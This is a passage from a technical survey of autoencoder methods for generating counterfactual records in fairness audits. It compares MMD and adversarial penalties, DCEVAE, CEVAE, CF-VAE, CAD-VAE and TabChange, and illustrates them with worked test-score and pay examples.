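The leakage of A into Z equals the information Z contains about the record, minus the information Z contains about the record once A is known. Penalizing Z lowers the first term, and training the decoder to reconstruct the record from both Z and A keeps the second term high. Most later methods also penalize the leakage directly.

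### Matching the groups' codes

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, compare the codes of the two groups using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a kernel, a function that measures how close two codes are. The usual choice is

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²),

which is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The MMD is then

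average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups.

With enough data, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the leaky test-score codes and γ = 0.5, the average is 0.577 within each group and 0.544 between them, which gives an MMD of about 0.07. For the correct codes, all three averages are 0.577 and the MMD is zero.

At each training step, the program encodes a batch of records, sorts the codes by group, computes the MMD and adjusts both networks to raise

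ELBO − β × MMD,

where the user chooses the weight β. With three or more groups, Louizos and colleagues compare each group's codes with everyone's. Comparing every pair of codes in a batch is slow, so they approximate the kernel with 500 random cosine functions, average each function over each group and compare the averages.

The penalty has to compare the groups with each other, because comparing the pooled codes with the prior reveals very little. The leaky test-score codes, pooled over two groups of equal size, have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.04, so they look almost standard normal. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, prove that leakage can be completely invisible in the pooled distribution. For example, if we divide a normal distribution into ten equally likely regions and label each code with its region, the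 codes are exactly normal overall, yet each one reveals its label.

They then trained five models on images of the ten handwritten digits. The pooled codes were close to normal, but a simple linear classifier could identify the digit from the code 74% to 100% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Four of the five models never received the digit as an input, so nothing in their training favored leaving it out of the code. The fifth did use the digits in training, yet the classifier identified the digit from its codes every time. When Bach and colleagues applied the MMD penalty to each digit's codes separately, the classifier's success on that model fell to 42.6%, still about four times the rate of guessing.

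### Training a network to predict A

Another approach trains a third network, called the adversary, to predict A from Z, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. In the version of Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, the encoder and decoder minimize, and the adversary r maximizes,

reconstruction loss + λ₁ MMD(all codes, prior) + λ₂ E[log r(A | Z)].

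The last term is the average log-probability that the adversary assigns to the person's true group. The MMD term replaces the ELBO's usual penalty and compares only the pooled codes with the prior, so removing A depends on the adversary. For each batch, training takes one step to improve the adversary and one to adjust the encoder and decoder against it.

Wang and colleagues give the mathematical justification for this design. Subtracting the mutual information between A and Z from the ELBO leaves the ideal solution where it was, because an ideal code has no such information to subtract. Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly, but the adversary supplies a lower bound:

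I(A; Z) ≥ H(A) + E[log r(A | Z)],

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A before seeing Z. Because this is a lower bound, a weak adversary underestimates the leakage, and an auditor who reads its failure as proof of independence may be wrong.

The adversary can also handle a continuous attribute such as age by predicting a mean and a variance instead of a group, whereas MMD would need enough people of every exact age to estimate a distribution of codes for each age.

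Grari and colleagues measured the remaining leakage by estimating the highest correlation between any function of Z and any function of A. This correlation is 0 when Z and A are independent and 1 when one determines the other. They compared the adversary with two forms of MMD, one that matches each group's codes to the prior and one that matches the groups' codes to each other. The results below are for encoders that received X, Y and A.

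| Data and attribute | No penalty | MMD to the prior | MMD between groups | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Bank marketing, age band | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Simulated car insurance, age band | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The adversary left the least dependence in every row. MMD did not reduce dependence on Adult, and matching the groups to each other increased it on COMPAS. The adversary also worked on continuous attributes. On motor insurance data, it reduced the dependence between the code and the driver's age from 0.90 to 0.29, though the reconstruction loss nearly doubled.

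These remaining values are not small. The dependence can look low even when the counterfactual is identical to the original. In the test-score example with groups of equal size, the code that leaks all six points has a dependence of only 0.29.

The insurance simulation also let Grari and colleagues test against true counterfactuals. They trained a predictor to give the same answer for each customer and that customer's generated counterfactuals, then measured how much its answers differed on the true counterfactuals. The average squared difference, on a log-odds scale, was 0.0014 when the training counterfactuals were generated with the adversary, 0.156 with MMD and 0.133 with no penalty. It was about 0.18 for a predictor without fairness training. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.2% with the adversary.

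This is good evidence that the adversary helps in training a fair predictor, but for an audit the generator must also get the size of the change in the score right. A predictor can learn to ignore the change equally well from examples that move the score by three points or by six. The auditor needs to know which change is correct, because a score of 67 fails and a score of 70 passes.

### Whether the encoder should see A and Y

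On the three real datasets with a two-valued attribute, the adversary reduced dependence on A the most when the encoder did not receive A. Dependence fell to 0.18 on Adult, 0.17 on COMPAS and 0.25 on the bank data. On Adult, the reconstruction loss was about 60% higher than with the same encoder without an adversary.

Leaving A out of the encoder's input has a drawback that these figures do not show. Two applicants from different groups who both scored 64 have background terms of 1 and 0.4, but an encoder that receives only the score must give them the same code. Grari and colleagues note that leaving A out amounts to assuming that Z and A are independent once the record is known, which is usually false. They raise this as a problem for MMD, but it affects abduction whichever penalty is used. It matters less when other columns reveal the group, as the values "husband" and "wife" do in Adult.

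Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, leave A out of the encoder. Their generator is the first stage of CLAIRE, which trains fair predictors for users who have no causal model. The encoder receives X and Y, the decoder receives the resulting code and A, and the user chooses either an MMD penalty averaged over every pair of groups or an adversary. The program then draws 20 codes per person, decodes each one under every value of A, and combines the results for each value, for example by taking the mean.

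Two of these choices cause difficulties in an audit. Jacob, the rejected law school applicant, has no first-year grade, so an encoder that requires Y as input cannot process his record. Averaging draws is also a problem, because the decision on an averaged record can differ from the average of the decisions. The applicant with 64 points passes in about 72% of single draws, but the mean of 20 draws almost always passes. Averaging categories also produces impossible values, such as an occupation that is 51% manager.

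On the law school data, Ma and colleagues compared predictions under different races, using Kusner and colleagues' causal model as the ground truth. The average distance between the distributions of predictions was 65.7 for a model that used every feature, 10.1 for one that left out race, 0.019 for CLAIRE with MMD and 0.018 for CLAIRE with the adversary. The predictor built from the causal model scored 0.019. The two penalties performed almost equally here, whereas Grari and colleagues found large differences between them. CLAIRE also trains its predictor with further constraints, so these results do not isolate the quality of its counterfactuals.

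### Changing the attribute twice

Han, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DualFair*, add a further condition to an autoencoder that already has an adversary. A person whose attribute changes and then changes back should end up with the original record. The program encodes the record x, decodes it with the new value a′, encodes the result and decodes that with the original value a. The cycle-consistency loss is minus the log-probability that this second pass gives to x, and the total loss is

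autoencoder loss − adversary's loss + cycle-consistency loss.

The adversary's loss has a minus sign because the generator gains when the adversary predicts badly.

For the applicant with 64 points, a correct generator changes the score to 70 and then back to 64. A generator that moved everyone to the other group's average of 60 would violate the condition, because it could not recover her original 64 from a score of 60. The condition therefore preserves information about the individual that an adversary may otherwise remove along with A.

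However, a cycle-consistency loss cannot detect leakage. The leaky generator turns 64 into 64 and back into 64, so the loss is zero. Han and colleagues introduce the loss to stabilize training and improve the generated records, and they rely on the adversary to remove A from the latent variable.

One of their checks has the same limitation. They trained a classifier only on counterfactual records from Adult and tested it on real ones. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks high earners above others, was 0.89, compared with 0.91 after training on the originals. The generated records are evidently realistic, but a classifier trained on exact copies of the originals would have scored 0.91, so this check can't show whether the records are good counterfactuals.

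### TabChange and the reward for small changes

Dahal and Kacker attribute the extra distance between the conditional autoencoder's records and the originals to leakage, whereas in the test-score example leakage left the record unchanged. Leakage can have either effect. During training, the decoder receives a man's code only with the value "male". If his code still carries his sex and the auditor enters "female", the decoder receives a combination that did not occur in training. A decoder that ignores A will copy the record, while one that relies on both inputs may alter features that have nothing to do with sex.

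If no other column's mutual information with the sensitive attribute A exceeds 0.1, the TabChange tool treats the association as weak and flips A. Otherwise, it trains an encoder and decoder against an adversary. Training focuses on reconstruction for the first few rounds, then gradually raises the adversary's weight to a cap. The adversary's loss gives extra weight to small groups so that the adversary cannot achieve a low loss by always guessing the majority.

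TabChange trains the network on Adult because the mutual information between sex and relationship is 0.27. In COMPAS, no column has mutual information above 0.02 with race, so TabChange flips the value of race instead.

The threshold is too high for the test-score example. With groups of equal size, the mutual information between group and score is 0.04. TabChange would flip the applicant's group, leave her score at 64 and find nothing wrong. It would train a network only if the effect of group membership exceeded nine points, and here the effect is six.

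The table gives each method's valid-counterfactual rate, the percentage of its records that pass Dahal and Kacker's test of regularities and distance.

| Data and attribute | What TabChange does | TabChange | Conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Trains a network | 63.9% | 32.8% |
| NLSB, sex | Trains a network | 69.5% | 28.6% |
| Synthetic, sex | Trains a network | 44.1% | 32.2% |
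| Synthetic, race | Trains a network | 26.8% | 49.5% |
| Bank marketing, age | Trains a network | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| ACS health coverage, sex | Trains a network | 1.5% | 97.4% |
| Adult, race | Flips | 100% | 0.7% |
| COMPAS, race | Flips | 100% | 12.2% |
| COMPAS, sex | Flips | 99.4% | 12.2% |
| Credit, sex | Flips | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Credit, age | Flips | 43.0% | 32.0% |

TabChange beats the conditional autoencoder in eight of the eleven cases, but five of those eight are plain flips. Where it trained a network, it won three times and lost three times. (On the bank data a diffusion model, which adds noise to a record and then removes it, beat both with 85.3%.)

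On the ACS census data, 99.1% of TabChange's records satisfied the regularities, so its worse performance was almost entirely due to distance. Along with information about sex, the adversary may have removed information the decoder needed to reconstruct other features.

In the credit data, the rate depends strongly on distance. No column there shares more than 0.04 with sex or age, yet only 45% of the records obeyed the regularities after sex was flipped, compared with 85% of the records generated by the conditional autoencoder. TabChange still won because a flipped record that breaks no regularity is closer to the original than almost any generated record.

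The valid-counterfactual rate therefore measures how little a method changes a record without making it implausible. Auditors have reason to avoid unnecessary changes, since a decision that changes because the generator randomly altered someone's occupation is not evidence of the effect of sex. But the rate penalizes a missing change only when the result breaks a regularity, as a female husband would. Flipping the applicant's sex and leaving her score at 64 therefore rates better than her true counterfactual, in which the score is 70. An auditor who chose a generator by this rate would tend to choose one that understates the influence of A, and would then underestimate the unfairness of the audited model.

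The distances also don't prove that leakage caused the conditional autoencoder's extra changes. Some of the extra distance may be ordinary reconstruction error, because the conditional autoencoder draws its codes at random, whereas TabChange's network gives each record a single fixed code. Decoding each record with its original value of A would show how much of the distance comes from this error.

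### Why independence is necessary but not enough

If the true background U is independent of A, then any code Z used in place of U must also be independent of A. If the distribution of Z differs between groups, Z contains something besides background. A classifier that predicts A from Z better than chance is therefore evidence of a fault in the generator.

That reasoning fails when the groups' backgrounds differ, as they did among the students admitted under the single pass mark. An MMD penalty or an adversary trained on those students would remove the difference from the codes, so the decoder would have to model it as an effect of A.

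Making the latent variable independent of A also does not prevent the decoder from changing features that are correlated with A but not caused by it. For example, the person's age changes in a counterfactual pair that Han and colleagues show from the Adult dataset.

Even when U is independent of A and A affects every feature, a code that is independent of A can still produce counterfactuals that describe the wrong person. For example, a code could reverse the ranking of applicants in the disadvantaged group. It would still have the same distribution in both groups, reconstruct every score, and recover the original score when the attribute is changed and then changed back. But it would give the applicant who scored 64 an incorrect counterfactual score of 50.

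## Causal effect autoencoders and the split between caused and correlated features

If one racial group is younger on average than another, a generator will still change people's ages when it changes their race, even if its latent variable is perfectly independent of race. To avoid this, a model has to treat features caused by the protected attribute A differently from those only correlated with it. The autoencoders that try to do this are based on one designed for medical data.

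### Proxies for a hidden confounder

*Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) introduced the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE), which estimates the effect of a treatment from records in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. The main difficulty is confounding, which arises when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Socio-economic status, for example, affects both which medication patients can get and how healthy they are. Hospitals rarely record it, but they do record proxies such as zip code and type of job.

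Suppose half of all patients are rich, and 80% of the rich but only 20% of the poor take a drug that does nothing. If 80% of the rich and 40% of the poor recover with or without it, 72% of the people who took the drug recover, compared with 48% of those who didn't. Comparing only patients from the same neighbourhood narrows this gap only slightly. If the neighbourhood indicates a patient's wealth correctly 75% of the time, the gap within each neighbourhood is still about 20 points, because those who took the drug are more often rich.

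CEVAE uses the proxies to infer the confounder. In its graph, the hidden confounder Z affects the features X, the treatment T and the outcome Y, and T affects Y. The distribution of the outcome for a patient with features x, if a doctor gave the treatment regardless of Z, is then

P(Y | X = x, do(T = 1)) = ∫ p(Y | T = 1, z) p(z | x) dz.

The model infers Z from the features alone, because a treatment imposed by the doctor is not evidence of the patient's wealth. In the example, a patient from a rich neighbourhood has a 75% chance of being rich, so the formula gives a 70% chance of recovery with or without the drug.

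Training raises the ELBO for this graph:

E_q[log p(X, T | Z) + log p(Y | T, Z)] − KL(q(Z | X, T, Y) ‖ p(Z)).

The encoder takes the treatment and the outcome as inputs, but neither is known yet for a new patient. Louizos and colleagues therefore add two terms, log q(T | X) and log q(Y | X, T), to train separate networks that predict the treatment and the outcome.

Earlier methods with proxies were guaranteed to find the true effect only if the confounder had a known number of categories or every relationship was linear with normal errors. CEVAE drops these requirements but also loses the guarantee. Louizos and colleagues prove that their formula gives the right effect if the model recovers the joint distribution of Z, X, T and Y. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) describes it as largely an open question whether models of this kind recover that distribution,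 even with unlimited data.

### Why a sensitive attribute is not like a treatment

CEVAE's graph would be wrong if an auditor used race or sex as the treatment T. The graph has no arrow from T to the features X because a patient's zip code and job are already settled when the doctor prescribes a drug. Race and sex come before nearly everything else in a record and affect much of it, so the graph would need an arrow from T to X.

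In the test-score example, CEVAE's decoder would have to produce the score from Z alone, without A. The code for the applicant with 64 points would therefore decode to about 64 whichever group the auditor entered, and the audit would amount to an attribute flip. Predictions of a later outcome would suffer too. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* that Z absorbs the effect of A on the features, so changing A afterwards leaves that effect in place.

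CEVAE's "individual" treatment effect is an average over everyone with the same features, whatever treatment they received. A counterfactual audit needs a different quantity, which must also account for the person's actual group, since a score of 64 implies a background of 1 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

CEVAE also has difficulty with small groups. It has separate networks for treated and untreated people, and each learns only from its own group. *Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder with Uniform Treatment* (2021) reports that CEVAE estimates average effects less accurately when the groups differ greatly in size. Auditors would often face this problem, because the people an audit is meant to protect often make up a small share of the records.

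### A version in which A causes the features

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, changed the graph so that A and the background U jointly produce both X and Y. Once U and A are known, X and Y are independent of each other. The result is essentially a conditional autoencoder whose decoder also predicts the outcome. It minimizes

−E_q[λ_x log p(X | Z, A) + λ_y log p(Y | Z, A)] + λ₁ MMD(all codes, prior) + λ₂ Σ_a MMD(codes of group a, prior).

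Pfohl and colleagues replace the usual penalty on each record's code with MMD terms, which measure the distance between distributions, because the usual penalty can lead to codes that contain no information about the record. The last term discourages leakage by pulling every group's codes towards the same prior.

The user no longer needs to find proxies for a confounder, but must assume that A has no causes in the model and that the background is independent of A. The model also allows A to affect any feature.

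### The hospital study

Pfohl and colleagues applied the model to Stanford Medicine records of 129,633 adults who had spent more than 24 hours in hospital. Each record had 368,117 features, nearly all indicating whether a particular diagnosis, procedure, prescription, laboratory test or type of visit appeared in the patient's history. The models used the information available just before midnight on the day of admission to predict whether the patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) and whether they would die in hospital (2.3% did). Separate experiments treated race or ethnicity, gender and age as the sensitive attribute.

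Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction for a patient and her counterfactual even if the two would have had different outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues consider this too strict for medicine, where overestimating risk leads to needless treatment and underestimating it leaves illness untreated. If a patient would have been at lower risk in another group, her counterfactual in that group should get a lower estimate.

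They therefore propose individual equalized counterfactual odds, which compares predictions only where the outcome is the same:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a} = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a′} = y, A = a).

This is an individual version of equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same false positive and false negative rates in every group.

The criterion can allow a prediction that reflects discrimination. If patients of one race stay longer because the hospital treats them worse, their outcome differs from their counterfactual outcome, so the criterion allows their prediction to differ from the counterfactual prediction. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their framework largely does not account for the possibility that past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes.

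To train a predictor h that meets the criterion, they minimize a loss with three parts:

J(h(x, a), y) + λ_CF Σ J(h(x′, a′), y′) + λ_CLP Σ 1[y = y′] (logit h(x′, a′) − logit h(x, a))².

Here J is the cross-entropy loss, x′ and y′ are the generated features and outcome, and the sums cover every group a′ other than the patient's own. The first two parts reward accurate predictions for the real patient and her counterfactuals. The last part penalizes differences between the real and counterfactual predictions, but only when the two outcomes match. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). If the model gives a patient a 20% chance of a long stay and her counterfactual a 30% chance, the squared difference between the logits is 0.29, so the penalty is 0.29 × λ_CLP if the outcomes match.

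With λ_CLP set to zero, the predictor was biased against Black patients in that it predicted a higher risk of a long stay for them. Changing a Black patient's race to any other group lowered the predicted probability on average, and changing anyone else's race to Black raised it, even though the comparison included only pairs with the same outcome. Modest values of λ_CLP greatly reduced these differences.

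The finding is weaker evidence about ordinary hospital models than it may seem. Pfohl and colleagues present it as an indication of the bias that standard training may produce, but their predictor took the latent code and A as inputs instead of the patient's record. The version with λ_CLP at zero also gave a weight of 10 to accuracy on generated counterfactuals, a term that standard training would not include. Black patients also had the highest rate of long stays in the data, 23.9%, compared with 18.7% to 20.4% in the other groups. A generator that assumes equal backgrounds attributes such differences to race, including any part that is due to age.

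The table shows the trade-off between AUC and fairness with respect to race. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who did not. The disparity is the average squared difference in logits between patients and their counterfactuals with the same outcome.

| Predictor | Long stay: AUC | Long stay: disparity | Death: AUC | Death: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
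| Ordinary network trained on the records | 0.851 | not measured | 0.893 | not measured |
| λ_CLP = 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| λ_CLP = 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.0106 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| λ_CLP = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
| λ_CLP = 1 | 0.845 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.0004 |
| λ_CLP = 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

For long stays, performance fell by 0.008, and the whole drop was already present at λ_CLP = 0, so it came from using codes and generated counterfactuals, not from the fairness penalty. For deaths, the same change lowered performance by 0.034, and the penalty lowered it by up to another 0.059.

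The disparities are calculated from counterfactuals that the same autoencoder generated, so they show that the training worked, but not that the predictor is fair to real patients. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that looks fair under their model may be unfair in reality, because a model can match the observed data and still be wrong about how those data arose.

### Splitting the features by hand

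In the hospital records, where race was the sensitive attribute, the decoder regenerated every feature, including the patient's age. Kim and colleagues designed the disentangled causal effect variational autoencoder (DCEVAE) to keep features like age fixed. The user divides the features into X_d, those caused by the sensitive attribute A, and X_r, the rest, which may be correlated with A but are not caused by it.

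Their example is a woman who attended a women-only school. If she had been a man, she would have gone to a different school, so the school belongs in X_d. Her birth year would have been the same, so it belongs in X_r, even if the women in the data are older than the men on average.

Each group of features has its own latent variable. Z_d must be independent of A because the decoder receives A separately when it produces X_d. The decoder produces X_r from Z_r alone, so Z_r can depend on A. For example, if the women in the data are older than the men, their values of Z_r must differ from the men's for the decoder to reproduce their ages. Pfohl and colleagues force their single code to be independent of A, and doing the same to Z_r would remove the information about this age difference.

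The ELBO has a reconstruction term for each part of the record and a penalty for each code:

log p(X_d, X_r, Y | A) ≥ E_q[log p(Y | A, Z_d, Z_r)] + E_q[log p(X_d | A, Z_d)] + E_q[log p(X_r | Z_r)] − KL(q(Z_d | A, X_d, Y) ‖ p(Z_d)) − KL(q(Z_r | A, X_r, Y) ‖ p(Z_r)).

(The published formula has plus signs before the last two terms, which must be a misprint, since the penalties lower the bound.)

A further penalty, called total correlation, keeps Z_d independent of both A and Z_r:

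TC = KL(q(A, Z_r, Z_d) ‖ q(A, Z_r) q(Z_d)).

The penalty is zero only when knowing a person's A and Z_r reveals nothing about Z_d. It can't be computed directly, so training uses a second network, the discriminator D, to estimate it. The program shuffles the Z_d values among the people in a batch, keeping each person's A and Z_r together, and D learns to distinguish real combinations from shuffled ones. The penalty is approximately the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over the real combinations, where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to "real". If the discriminator can't distinguish the two kinds, it returns 0.5 and the penalty is zero. If it returns 0.8 for every real combination, the penalty is 1.39. The encoder and decoder are trained to minimize the negative ELBO plus a multiple of this penalty.

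To generate a counterfactual, the auditor encodes the record, changes A, decodes X_d and Y, and copies X_r from the original.

### What the split corrects and what it leaves

Copying a correlated feature's original value into the counterfactual does not correct the other features that changed with it. Suppose people with A = 1 are 30 years old on average and everyone else is 40, with the same spread in each group. Everyone earns £20,000 plus £500 for each year of age, and A affects neither age nor pay. When the auditor changes A from 1 to 0, a conditional autoencoder with a fully independent code turns a 30-year-old who earns £35,000 into a 40-year-old who earns £40,000. If the auditor then restores the original age, the counterfactual is a 30-year-old who earns £40,000, and the extra £5,000 looks like an effect of A.

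DCEVAE can avoid this error if pay is the outcome Y. The decoder for Y receives Z_r, which contains the person's age, so it can learn that pay depends on age and not on A. But if pay is in X_d, its decoder receives only A and Z_d. Since Z_d is independent of A, the decoder must attribute the whole £5,000 to A, as the conditional autoencoder does.

This matters more for an audit than for Kim and colleagues' task, because they estimate effects on an outcome in the data, whereas an auditor feeds the altered features to another model. DCEVAE's graph also implies that, among people with the same A, the features in X_d are unrelated to those in X_r. For the Adult census data, Kim and colleagues put age in X_r and marital status in X_d, so knowing a man's age would not help predict whether he is married.

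The auditor does not need to know how the features in X_d affect one another, but the result depends on putting each feature in the right group. In the test-score example, the applicant's counterfactual score is 70 and she passes if the auditor puts the score in X_d, but it stays at 64 and she fails if the auditor puts it in X_r. The autoencoder can reconstruct every real score in either case, so a good reconstruction does not show that the split is right.

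Kim and colleagues prove that their model gives the correct counterfactual effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the latent and observed variables, but it may not recover that distribution. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) identifies the lack of theoretical guarantees as a key shortcoming of earlier neural methods.

### Results on Adult and CelebA

Kim and colleagues tested DCEVAE on Adult, with sex as A and an income above $50,000 as Y. They put race, age and native country in X_r and everything else in X_d. They estimated the total effect of sex, which is the difference between the share of people who would have high incomes if everyone were one sex and the share if everyone were the other. They also estimated this effect within four subgroups defined by race and native country. The last column below gives the average distance between the published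 subgroup estimates and their reference values.

| Model | Total effect | Average error in the subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 0.1936 | – |
| CausalGAN, full causal graph | 0.1959 | 0.032 |
| CausalGAN, the graph DCEVAE uses | 0.2432 | 0.059 |
| DCEVAE | 0.1831 | 0.023 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 0.1510 | 0.031 |
| Pfohl and colleagues' model | 0.1480 | 0.028 |
| CEVAE | 0.0954 | 0.067 |

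CausalGAN is a generative adversarial network whose parts follow a causal graph. Its estimate of the total effect was the closest to the reference when it had the full graph, and DCEVAE's was the closest among the models without one. CEVAE's estimate was only half the reference effect, as one would expect if its latent variable absorbs the influence of sex on the other features. Across the four subgroups, DCEVAE had the smallest average error, but the conditional autoencoder was closer in two of them.

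Kim and colleagues label the reference value "real data", but nobody can observe what a woman in the census would have earned as a man. The same total effect and four subgroup values appear in *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). In that paper, Xu, Wu and colleagues reduced every Adult variable to two values, estimated a causal graph from the simplified data and calculated the effects in that setting. The result therefore shows that DCEVAE agrees with another causal model, whose graph may be wrong.

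The test is also a weak check on counterfactuals for individuals. If sex has no causes in the graph, the total effect equals the unadjusted difference between men's and women's rates of high income. Any generator that reproduces that difference will then score well, even if it gives particular people the wrong occupation or marital status.

The other test used CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of faces, and changed whether the person had a mustache. When adding a mustache to a woman, the conditional autoencoder tended to turn her into a man, because mustaches and being male are correlated in the data, while DCEVAE kept her a woman. A classifier assigned the same sex to the counterfactual and the model's own reconstruction of the original in 93.9% of cases for DCEVAE and 85.8% for the conditional autoencoder. A face-matching program matched the two images as the same person in 98%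 of DCEVAE's pairs and 42% of the conditional autoencoder's.

However, a classifier found the intended mustache label in only about 50% of DCEVAE's images, and the other autoencoders did no better. A model that barely changes a face can easily preserve its other features. The images show that the split helps protect correlated features, but they don't show that DCEVAE reliably makes the intended change.

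### Relations between concepts

*Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces the counterfactual fairness variational autoencoder (CF-VAE), which requires a different kind of causal knowledge. The user supplies a graph of a few broad concepts, each covering several features. For example, intelligence might cover grades and level of education, and it might affect career. Xu and colleagues argue that experts can agree on such a graph more easily than on one that covers every feature.

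The encoder computes a code Z from X, with one coordinate per concept. The model then combines the coordinates according to the graph:

Z′ = (I − Cᵀ)⁻¹ Z,

where I is the identity matrix and C contains the strength of each effect. The user supplies these strengths as well as the arrows. For Adult, Xu and colleagues use three concepts, in which the first affects the second and third and the second affects the third, and set every strength to 1. The equation then gives

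Z′₁ = Z₁, Z′₂ = Z₁ + Z₂, Z′₃ = 2Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃.

Z₁ contributes to the third concept twice, directly and through the second. The paper's expansion omits the indirect contribution. For the law school data, Xu and colleagues set every strength to zero, so Z′ equals Z and the graph has no effect.

Training uses the ELBO with two penalties. The first, a total-correlation penalty, makes the coordinates of Z independent of one another. The second discourages similarity between Z′ and a separate code for A, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Codes at right angles have a cosine of zero but can still be statistically dependent.

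Leakage is a more basic problem for CF-VAE because its decoder rebuilds X from Z′ without receiving A. Accurate reconstruction therefore requires Z′ to contain any influence of A on X, so the cosine penalty meant to remove that influence conflicts with the ELBO. Xu and colleagues prove that a predictor based on Z′ is counterfactually fair, but the proof assumes perfect representation learning, with no path of influence from A to Z′.

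Their experiments do not test this assumption. They flip the sensitive attributes, leave X unchanged and count how many predictions change. On Adult, 3.1% of a logistic regression's predictions changed when it used Z′, compared with 6.8% when it used every attribute. If the code depended only on X, no predictions would change in this test, even if everyone's sex could be inferred from the code.

CF-VAE also can't generate counterfactual samples for an audit, because changing A has no effect on the features it decodes. Xu and colleagues intended it for training fair predictors and explicitly set aside generating counterfactual data.

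### A code for shared content

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-VAE*, remove the need for a causal graph altogether. Their correlation-aware disentangled autoencoder, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, needs only examples labelled with a target, such as whether a person is smiling, and a sensitive attribute, such as gender. It divides each image into four codes:

- Z_Y contains information about the target.
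- Z_A contains information about the sensitive attribute.
- Z_R contains information relevant to both.
- Z_X contains everything else, such as the background.

The shared code, Z_R, exists because complete separation is often impossible. In CelebA, a mustache is related both to gender and to whether people label a face as attractive. If a model must put the mustache entirely in one code or the other, it either leaks information about gender or loses information about the target.

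During training, one classifier predicts the target from Z_Y and Z_R, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from Z_A and Z_R. Of two adversarial classifiers, one predicts the sensitive attribute from Z_Y and the other predicts the target from Z_A. The encoder learns to make their predictions as uncertain as possible, which pushes the shared information into Z_R. Another loss prevents Z_R from encoding all the information about both labels, and a total-correlation penalty discourages dependence between the codes.

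Ma and colleagues compared CAD-VAE with six other autoencoders. When a classifier used the codes to detect smiles in CelebA, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 91.9% for the next best method, and it had the smallest violation of equalized odds. It did less well on demographic parity, where its score of 0.112 was more than twice that of the best method, at 0.051. (Lower is better.)

CAD-VAE creates a counterfactual by replacing some of a photograph's codes with those from a second photograph. Replacing a woman's Z_A with a man's changes her apparent gender. Replacing Z_R too can add a mustache, and replacing a man's codes with a woman's can add makeup. Ma and colleagues found that swapping codes reduced image quality less with CAD-VAE than with the other methods, but this comparison does not test whether the result shows what the person would have looked like.

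The choice of the second photograph also affects the answer. A counterfactual needs the person's own background, but the mustache comes from whichever man the auditor chose. Using another man's photograph could change the generated face and, in turn, the audited model's decision.

Z_R also does not distinguish caused features from correlated ones. It contains whatever helps CAD-VAE predict both labels, whether or not A causes it, while DCEVAE's Z_r contains what the user says A does not cause. The auditor still has to decide whether to replace Z_R, and sometimes neither choice is right. If Z_R contains both makeup, which depends on gender, and age, which does not, replacing the code changes the person's age and keeping it leaves the makeup unchanged.

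## Building a causal graph into the autoencoder

A full causal graph shows the arrows between individual features, so a generator can use it to determine which features should change and by how much. In the earlier example, people with A = 1 are younger, pay rises with age, and A affects neither. A generator that follows the graph leaves a 30-year-old's age unchanged when A changes, because no arrow leads from A to age. It then computes pay from age and A. It can learn from the data that A makes no difference once age is known, so pay stays at £35,000. DCEVAE could do this only if pay were the outcome Y.

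A graph also shows the routes by which A affects a feature. Suppose the test scores depend on years of schooling, S, which in turn depend on group:

S = 12 − 2A + 2U₁
X = 24 + 3S + 8U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are independent standard normal variables. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = 60 − 6A + 6U₁ + 8U₂. Since 6U₁ + 8U₂ has a standard deviation of 10, the scores have the same distribution as before. Suppose the applicant with A = 1 and 64 points has 12 years of schooling. Abduction gives U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0.5, so with A = 0 she would have had 14 years of schooling and 70 points.

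A conditional autoencoder with a single latent variable could also produce 14 and 70, but it cannot separate the effect that passes through schooling from the rest.

### One autoencoder per feature

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, train a separate conditional autoencoder for each feature that has causes in the graph. Their aim was to advise people on what to change after a model had refused them a loan, but an auditor can use the same generator. For a feature X_r with direct causes, or parents, pa(r), the model is

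p(x_r | x_pa(r)) ≈ ∫ p(x_r | x_pa(r), z_r) p(z_r) dz_r.

The auditor encodes each feature together with its parents, which gives one latent code per feature. The auditor then changes A and runs the decoders in causal order, giving each one the new values of its feature's parents. In the example, the schooling decoder runs first and passes 14 years to the score decoder. Features that A does not influence keep their original values.

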